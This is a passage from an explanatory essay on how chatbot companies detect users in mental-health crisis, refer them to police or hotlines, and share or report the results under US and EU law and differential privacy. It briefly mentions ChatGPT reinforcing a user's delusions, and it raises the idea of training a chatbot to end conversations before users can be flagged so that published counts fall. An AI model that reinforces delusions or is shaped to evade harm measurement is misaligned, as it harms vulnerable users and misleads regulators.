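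In this case the system detected the account and a person reviewed it, so a better classifier would not have changed the outcome, but a lower threshold for referral to police might have. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had since loosened its criteria and would refer the same account if it were found today. Even with a referral, police would have needed grounds to act eight months before the attack. The public knows about this account only because of the attack. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many similar accounts reviewers closed that June, or how many of their owners never hurt anyone.

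The ban itself may have made things worse in one respect, because OpenAI could no longer see what the person was writing on that account. It ended the company's service to the account but helped nobody. A provider that bans a user over a possible threat and tells no one has protected its service more than the public.

OpenAI told the FBI about a 25-year-old Florida man who had written to ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month, according to 凤凰网's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), a Chinese report based on USA Today. In May 2026, federal agents gave the local sheriff two months of the man's messages. The woman had saved many harassing texts from him. He pleaded guilty to aggravated stalking, written threats to kill and unlawful use of a phone, and received eight years' probation with no formal conviction.

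The referral may have saved her life, though nobody can know whether the man would have carried out his threat. The texts gave police evidence from outside the chatbot, which most flagged conversations lack. The officer who read the ChatGPT conversation received only the man's messages, not ChatGPT's replies. Omitting the replies protected no particular person's privacy, and without them a reader can't tell whether the chatbot had calmed him or encouraged him.

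### Whether providers should have a duty to act

Supporters of a duty to act can point to *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), in which California's supreme court held that a therapist whose patient seriously threatens someone must take reasonable care to protect that person. It seems odd that a company could have the same threat in writing and have no duty to the victim. US law on stored communications allows providers to disclose user data voluntarily in an emergency but sets no specific safety standard, according to 虎嗅网's *第一个被AI 报警抓进去的人* (2026), a Chinese analysis of the Florida case.

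The comparison is weaker than it looks because a therapist knows the patient, can ask questions and sees perhaps a few dozen people, whereas OpenAI has text from hundreds of millions. At the error rates in the earlier example, most of its flags would be wrong. A badly written duty could also discourage monitoring. If it covered only the dangers a provider had detected, the easiest way to comply would be to detect fewer. A duty to look for danger would remove that incentive, but it would require the provider to scan every user's conversations.

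False alarms matter more for some actions than for others. Suppose that a flag is correct with probability *p*, that acting on a real case does an amount of good *B*, and that acting on a false alarm does an amount of harm *H*. Acting is worthwhile on average if

p > H / (B + H)

If an unneeded crisis message does a hundredth as much harm as a needed one does good, *p* has to exceed only about 1% to justify sending it. For a police visit, *p* has to exceed 33% if the harm of an unneeded visit is half the benefit of a needed one. Nobody can measure *B* and *H* precisely, but a provider should still not use one threshold for every action, because a classifier accurate enough to trigger a hotline message may be far too inaccurate to justify a police visit.

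Police visits can also harm people who really are in crisis. American officers have shot people they were sent to check on, and a visit will confirm the fears of someone who already believes the authorities are watching. OpenAI's reluctance to refer self-harm cases to the police is easier to defend on these grounds than on privacy alone. The argument is weaker for threats to others, because someone who never agreed to the risk may die if nobody intervenes.

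### Whether people stop confiding

The formula leaves out the harm to users who are never flagged. If users expect a company to read their conversations, some may stop mentioning suicidal thoughts, and the chatbot then can't suggest help. 虎嗅网 raises this concern about the Florida case but provides no data to support it.

The best evidence comes from other settings. Jonathon Penney's *Chilling Effects* (2016) found that views of Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell after the 2013 revelations about US government surveillance. This suggests that people avoid sensitive subjects when they think someone is watching, though reading about terrorism is very different from asking for help. Griffin Edwards's *Doing Their Duty* (2014) is more relevant. It compared US states as they adopted different versions of the Tarasoff rule, and estimated that requiring therapists to warn potential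 victims raised homicides by 5%. Patients may have stopped confiding in therapists, or therapists may have avoided dangerous patients. But 5% is a surprisingly large effect, given how few killers tell a therapist first, so other differences between the states may explain some of it.

For chatbots, the evidence is only anecdotal, and it is mixed. The Florida man described his plans for weeks to a chatbot whose company had a policy that allowed it to report him. The Ash user invented a code for self-harm that the app's safety classifier did not catch, though perhaps not to avoid detection.

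Ordinary monitoring would be a poor way to find out whether users are hiding their distress. If a widely reported arrest made people hide their suicidal thoughts, the provider's count of users in crisis would fall, which would look like success. An experiment would be more informative. A provider could explain its review policy prominently to a random half of new users and compare how often the two groups mention distress. It could publish the difference as an aggregate figure, without acting on any individual. Surveys of both groups could then help show whether people felt less distressed or only wrote about it less.

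A review is least likely to deter users when they ask for it themselves. Brooks tried and failed to get someone at OpenAI to look at his conversation. A button that sent a conversation to a trained reviewer would have exposed only what he chose to share. The button would not help people who have no doubts, but Brooks had doubts early on and told ChatGPT about them.

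## Who should see the results

Safety engineers, regulators and journalists may all want to know how often a chatbot reinforces users' delusions. Most of them need only a small set of numbers and some way to check them, not the conversations themselves. Chatbot companies now decide almost entirely for themselves who gets the numbers and who can check them. Several state laws that take effect in 2027 will change this, though less than their supporters first hoped.

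### Inside the company

Safety staff need the most detail, because they have to read flagged conversations to measure precision and notice new patterns early enough to change the model. The company can give them that detail, since it holds the data and writes the access rules. The main danger is that labels reach colleagues with other goals. Users who are emotionally attached to a chatbot are probably the least likely to cancel, so a list of them would be valuable to a sales team. Platformer pointed out that OpenAI is trying to reduce emotional dependence on ChatGPT while also encouraging people to depend on it for work, entertainment and web browsing.

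A California law signed in September 2026 will bar companies from selling personal information that a child reveals to a companion chatbot or using the child's conversations to target advertising (GovBuddy, *SB 1119*, 2026). Companies may still use the information to protect users' safety. The rules start in July 2027 and do not cover adults like Allan Brooks.

Companies also choose which results to publish. Steven Adler, the former OpenAI researcher who studied Brooks's conversation, warned in a post quoted by Raicu that companies tend to release material suggesting they are "on top of mental health impacts". A company that picks its severity threshold after seeing the data can usually find a figure that is both accurate and reassuring.

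### What state regulators and the public will receive

New York's law on AI companions requires companies to have a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring users to a crisis service. The law carries penalties of up to $15,000 a day but does not require companies to file reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws*. The state's attorney general can therefore punish a company that has no protocol, but receives no regular data on whether the protocols work.

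The California Legislature went further with *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), which has been in force since January 2026. Starting on July 1, 2027, operators of companion chatbots must send the state's Office of Suicide Prevention an annual report that gives the number of times they referred users to crisis services in the previous calendar year and describes their protocols for handling suicidal thoughts. The Office will post data from the reports online. Eichen and Leong (2026) explain in *Adam's Law* that the California law probably covers some general-purpose chatbots too, because it defines a companion chatbot by what it can do.

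A referral count is a poor measure of how many people are in crisis. Suppose two companies each have a million users, 1,500 of whom show signs of suicidal intent, and each sends one referral to every user its classifier flags.

| | Recall | Specificity | Referrals to people in crisis | Referrals to others | Reported total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 90% | 99.9% | 1,350 | 999 | 2,349 |
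| Company B | 95% | 99.0% | 1,425 | 9,985 | 11,410 |

Company B reports almost five times as many referrals as the other company, although both have the same number of users in crisis. Making more referrals may also be the better choice, because an unnecessary hotline message does little harm. But a reader of the state's website could easily conclude that Company B's chatbot was more dangerous.

One person can also account for many referrals. OpenAI says ChatGPT directed Adam Raine to seek help more than 100 times, and each time might have counted as a referral. The law does not specify whether to count referrals only in California or everywhere.

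Companies cannot fix these problems within the report. To protect privacy, the law bars identifiers and personal information, but it also limits the report to the listed items, which leaves no obvious place for the number of users. Companies must use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation", but they don't have to report what they measure. The law also doesn't require them to add random noise to the counts or withhold small ones, so an app with a few dozen users might have to report a single referral. The report doesn't cover delusions or emotional dependence.

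*Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (Gluck, 2026) shows that Oregon and Washington will require operators themselves to publish the number of referrals, under laws that take effect on January 1, 2027. Oregon's law also requires clinical best practices for users who keep expressing suicidal thoughts after a referral, but the published count will not show how often users do so.

Twelve states had laws on companion chatbots by September 2026, and those in New York, California and Hawaii were already in effect (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026, *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers*). These laws may not last, because a draft U.S. Senate bill reported that month would override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

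### What federal regulators can demand

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, can demand much more than a count. In September 2025 it ordered Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI, but not Anthropic, to explain how they test and monitor their chatbots for harm to children and teenagers. It also asked how they make money from engagement and what they do with personal information from conversations.

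The FTC used its Section 6(b) power, which lets it study an industry without accusing any company of breaking the law. The FTC can ask for internal definitions and measurements that companies have never published. But it may not publish trade secrets, and its reports can take years. It sent similar orders to social media and video companies in December 2020 and published its findings in September 2024, a period in which a chatbot company would replace its models many times.

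Regulators rarely need to know who the users are. A government could do little harm with a national count, but it could use a list of accounts labeled "possible psychosis" in decisions about child custody, gun permits or immigration. A regulator that suspects the count is false could inspect the classifier's instructions and have an auditor check a sample, rather than ask for the list.

### What an auditor may see

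SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine, requires independent child safety audits for chatbots that allow child users. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*, write that no other American law requires operators of companion chatbots to undergo such audits. The first audits are due by January 1, 2029, with further audits every two years. A chatbot released after that date must be audited before release.

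The auditor examines whether the company has followed the law and what tests it ran on its safeguards. The auditor has a right to "all documentation reasonably necessary" for the audit, but the law doesn't specify whether that includes users' conversations. The company can also restrict note-taking and require the auditor to work on its premises. These limits protect users, but an auditor who sees only documents can't tell whether the classifier labels conversations correctly.

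The company must send the attorney general a summary and post a shorter one on its website. The attorney general can get the full report only "for cause", with redactions for trade secrets and individual privacy, and must keep it confidential. Companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032. The exemption probably covers Character.AI, whose consumer platform recently drew a winning bid of $32 million.

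An earlier version of the bill would have given outsiders more information. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's July analysis, *SB 1119* (2026), that version required annual audits, with every report sent to the attorney general. The attorney general would have published yearly findings and given qualified researchers anonymized, aggregated audit data. Companies would also have had to consider data from actual use when they assessed risks. The final law contains none of these provisions, so a company could complete its risk assessment using only test conversations. OpenAI's results for GPT-5.1 showed that tests and live use can lead to opposite conclusions.

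Business groups led by the California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber, 2026) objected that too few firms can audit AI systems and that sharing audits with researchers could expose sensitive business information. The first objection is reasonable, since few auditors have experience with classifiers for rare psychiatric symptoms. The second is a better argument for redacting trade secrets than for withholding aggregated safety data.

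### Researchers and Europe's access law

Outside researchers need to apply their own definitions of harm and compare people who were harmed with people who stayed well. They could also misuse the data, for example by publishing a case that a user's family would recognize. Today they mostly rely on donated logs, public collections such as WildChat, or access that a company chooses to offer, as Anthropic did in its 2026 pilot.

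Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers a right to request unpublished data from some large services to study "systemic risks", which include serious harm to people's mental well-being. A national regulator must approve each project. Researchers must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and make their results available free of charge. The detailed rules took effect in October 2025.

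Article 40 covers only online platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated as very large, a status that requires at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The law defines an online platform as a service that spreads its users' information to the public, and a private conversation with a chatbot doesn't fit that definition well. A chatbot with a search feature has a better chance of qualifying as a search engine. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's search feature had about 120 million monthly users in the EU in the six months to September 2025, and the Commission said it was assessing whether to designate the service. But if a designation covered only search, researchers might still have no right to data on conversations like Brooks's, which were not searches.

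Even a clear right to data can take years to enforce. In October 2025 the EU accused Meta and TikTok of failing to give researchers adequate access, as Platformer noted. In December it fined the social network X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers.

### How Facebook's dataset lost half its American users

Facebook's experience shows why researchers need a way to check the data they receive. In March 2018, news organizations reported that the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on millions of Facebook users through an academic's personality quiz. The next month, Facebook announced that it would give researchers data on elections and misinformation through Social Science One, a new organization led by the political scientist Gary King and the law professor Nathaniel Persily. After the scandal, Facebook was reluctant to share records about individuals and took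 almost two years to prepare the dataset.

The version released in February 2020 described 38 million web addresses that people had shared publicly on Facebook, generally at least 100 times each. For each address, it showed how many people had viewed, clicked, shared or reacted to it, broken down by country, month, age group and gender. It also divided American users by political leaning, which Facebook inferred from the pages they followed. Facebook added noise to the counts under differential privacy, so researchers could study the spread of false stories without learning what any one person had read.

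Georgina Evans and King showed in *Statistically Valid Inferences from Differentially Private Data Releases* (2023) that the noise could make standard methods exaggerate a relationship, hide it or even reverse its direction. They were able to develop corrections because Facebook had published how much noise it added.

Researchers could not correct for a different error, which Facebook had not disclosed. In August 2021, Facebook published a separate report on the most widely viewed content in the United States. Fabio Giglietto, a researcher at the University of Urbino, compared it with the dataset and found that the numbers did not match. Facebook then acknowledged that the dataset left out American users whose political leanings it could not infer, about half of its US users, according to The New York Times. It apologized and called the omission a technical error. By then, researchers had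 been using the data for a year and a half.

The missing half, people who rarely follow political pages, may read very different news from people who do, so leaving them out could have changed the results of many studies. The privacy guarantee still held, so checking it would not have revealed the omission.

A chatbot provider could easily make a similar mistake, such as leaving out users who had turned off chat history, and still publish a rate with a small ε and a narrow error bar. Giglietto found Facebook's error only because the company had published two overlapping figures. Publishing a second figure as a cross-check uses some of the privacy budget, but often very little. If a provider splits an ε of 1 equally between two counts of affected users, the noise in each rises from ±3 to ±6.

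### The order for 20 million conversations

Courts usually need detailed evidence about a few people or events. In a suit over one user's death, for example, that user's conversations may be essential. But courts can also order a company to hand over records of people who have nothing to do with the case, as they did in the copyright litigation between news organizations and OpenAI.

The New York Times and other publishers accuse OpenAI of using their articles without permission. They wanted ChatGPT logs to see how often the chatbot reproduced their work for ordinary users. In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep conversations it would otherwise have deleted, including ones that users had deleted, which OpenAI normally erased within 30 days. The requirement to keep new conversations ended that September.

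The publishers asked for 120 million conversations, and OpenAI offered a random sample of 20 million from December 2022 to November 2024. OpenAI later proposed to search the sample and hand over only the relevant conversations, arguing that more than 99.99% of the sample had nothing to do with the case. On November 7, 2025, Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the entire sample after removing identifying details.

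OpenAI asked her to reconsider, and she refused on December 2. She accepted that users' privacy mattered, but said it was one factor among several and could not outweigh the conversations' clear relevance and the small burden on the company. She relied on the sample's limited size, the removal of identifying details, and an order restricting who could see the conversations. OpenAI appealed to District Judge Sidney Stein, who upheld her decision on January 5, 2026. He found that she did not have to choose the least intrusive way to get the evidence.

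These safeguards are informal, and removing names does not make every conversation anonymous. In Sharma and colleagues' study of Claude, one in 300 conversations involved a user in acute crisis. At that rate, the sample would include about 67,000 such conversations. Although the publishers' lawyers and experts have no interest in finding these users and would be breaking a court order if they misused the data, the users had no say in the decision.

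This is a good reason for a provider that monitors mental health to keep as little data as possible. Lawyers in a wrongful-death case would have a stronger argument for seeing a list of users labeled "suicidal" than the publishers had for seeing unrelated chats. Differential privacy would not protect the list. Deleting labels quickly would help, but the May 2025 order shows that a court can stop routine deletion once a lawsuit begins.

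Safety laws can also add to the records that courts may later demand. If a company notifies a parent that a child is at imminent risk, SB 1119 requires it to keep the related conversations for at least three years. The same applies if the company knows that a child died or seriously harmed themselves because of the conversations. A family may need these records to find out what happened, but they are also among the most sensitive the company holds.

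### When a label counts as health data

European data protection law treats health information as a special category that companies may not process without explicit consent or another specific exception. The rule also covers inferred information. In 2022, the EU's highest court ruled that data count as sensitive if they indirectly reveal something sensitive. In 2024, it held that an online order for pharmacy medicines is health data even if it is only probable that the customer will take them. A label of "possible psychosis" on an account would very likely count as health data too, despite the word "possible".

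A provider could ask European users for explicit consent to monitoring, but the count would miss anyone who refused. An exception for research and statistics requires a basis in EU or national law and safeguards such as collecting as little data as possible. These rules don't cover a published count that can't be traced to anyone, but they do cover the process of producing it, because software first has to label individual people's conversations.

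Washington State's My Health My Data Act protects some health information that HIPAA does not. It covers health information that a company derives from other data, including by machine learning, and generally requires consent unless the company needs the information to provide something the consumer asked for. It is debatable whether counting delusional spirals is part of providing a chatbot.

Users have a claim to see their own labels. European law entitles people to a copy of the personal data a company holds about them, and SB 1119 preserves parents' existing right to request a child's data. Seeing a label of "possible psychosis" could be distressing, particularly for someone who already feels watched. But a novelist who is wrongly given that label can't correct it without seeing it.

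### The case for keeping results inside the company

Every additional recipient can leak or misuse data, so it is safer to share the results with few people. A company can also look for problems more freely if it doesn't have to publish what it finds. After OpenAI released its estimates in October 2025, headlines described hundreds of thousands of users in crisis, while companies that had measured nothing got no such coverage. If publishing brings mostly criticism, managers may decide not to measure.

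Company-only access also uses the least privacy budget. Staff can run a thousand analyses without adding to the total ε, as long as the results stay with people already trusted with the data.

However, nobody else can check a company that defines the harm, measures it and decides whether to publish the result. Facebook had no apparent reason to leave out half its American users, and its staff still missed the error for a year and a half. A chatbot company does have a reason to report little harm. Secrecy may encourage honest measurement inside the company, but outsiders can't tell whether it does.

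### The case for approved outside queries

In one arrangement, researchers write a question or a classifier, an independent panel approves it, and the company's software runs it. Only the result leaves the system, with random noise added. Researchers can test a definition of harm that the company would not have chosen, and no outsider reads a conversation. If the software ran in protected hardware, the researchers could also verify that it was the approved version.

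The company would still control the data going in, as Facebook did, but it should not decide which questions the panel approves, because it could then reject the most awkward ones. Anthropic let the groups in its pilot choose their own questions, which is encouraging, but it also chose the groups and could end the program at any time.

The privacy budget is a more serious limit here. Suppose 20 research groups each want ten counts of affected users in a year, and the total ε for everything a person writes is 1. Each of the 200 counts gets an ε of 0.005, so its noise is ±600. The more careful accounting described earlier reduces this to about ±230, with an overall δ of one in a million.

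| People with the sign | Noise of ±600 | Noise of ±230 |
|---|---|---|
| 560,000 | 0.1% | 0.04% |
| 10,000 | 6% | 2.3% |
| 1,140 | 53% | 20% |
| 100 | 600% | 230% |

A company as large as OpenAI therefore can't plausibly cite the budget as a reason to refuse a few hundred questions about common signs. For a small company, or for a rare sign in one language, the budget could run out after a handful of questions. The panel would then have to choose among the researchers, and a wasted question would leave less of the budget for everyone else. Researchers can avoid some waste by testing their questions on public conversations first.

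### The case for mandatory public counts

A legal requirement would cover companies that would rather not measure, and it would stop any company from ending a series when the numbers get worse. With such a requirement, readers could have compared OpenAI's first estimates with new ones a year later, which Platformer had hoped to see. Fixed annual counts also use little privacy budget. Twelve counts with an ε of 0.05 each would use a total ε of 0.6, and each count would have noise of ±60. This noise is negligible for ChatGPT and about 9% for a company with 700 affected users. The remaining 0.4 would allow eight outside queries with the same noise.

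But the numbers companies publish aren't necessarily comparable, as the referral counts show. Regulators would have to specify which sign of harm to count, in what unit and over what period, and an independent organization would have to test the classifiers. It could keep a secret set of donated and synthetic conversations and run every company's classifier on it. This would reveal large differences in recall without exposing any company's users. Measuring the false alarm rate in ordinary traffic would still require checking a sample of real conversations.

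Companies would also have an incentive to lower the number without helping anyone. They could make the classifier flag fewer conversations, or train the chatbot to end conversations before a user said enough to be flagged. A fixed list of harms would also miss new ones.

Mandatory counts are still the best starting point, because they reveal so little about users and apply to every company. Auditors need to test the classifier on real conversations, and part of the budget should go to questions that outsiders choose. Staff would keep reading some conversations to find new harms, and donated logs would let outsiders do the same independently. None of this requires sending private conversations to the public, a regulator or most researchers.

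### What a checkable report would contain

The table shows what a useful report might include, using the example of a million users from the discussion of classifier errors.

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Definition | Possible psychosis or mania in the user's own messages, with the full labeling instructions attached |
| Unit and period | Users active from March 1 to 7 |
| Who is missing | Business accounts and users who turned off chat history, with an estimate of their number |
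| Flagged share | 0.163%, or 1,629 users |
| Recall | 90%, with the number of real cases tested and a margin of error |
| Specificity | 99.90%, give or take 0.06 percentage points, from 10,000 harmless users |
| Corrected share | 0.07%, with a plausible range from almost zero to 0.14% |
| Privacy unit | Everything one person writes in the year |
| Privacy loss | ε of 1 for this count, a δ of zero, and the total for all releases that year |
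| Noise added for privacy | ±3 users, or 0.0003 percentage points |
| Change of method | New classifier since February, with the old and new versions run on the same week |

In this example, the uncertainty in specificity could shift the corrected share more than 200 times as much as the privacy noise could. A company that published only its ε and the noise level would make its estimate look more precise than it is.

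Companies should also report error rates separately for each major language, along with who labeled the test conversations and how often the labelers disagreed. A company that reports what its chatbot did, as well as what users wrote, needs a separate definition and error rates for the chatbot's behavior. A company that has not measured specificity should say so and not publish a corrected share.

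The entry on changes of method would prevent the kind of confusion seen in Ash's figures, where most of an apparent fall came from a new threshold. Publishing counts from both versions of the classifier uses some extra budget, but without them, readers might attribute a drop to a safer chatbot when it came from the change in classifier.

The report should also describe the attackers the company considered, such as someone who creates fake accounts or already knows most of the people in a group. Desfontaines argues that companies that don't use differential privacy should at least explain why they don't need it. A company may have a good explanation for an internal summary that only a few trained people can open, but it would find the omission much harder to justify in a monthly report that anyone can download.
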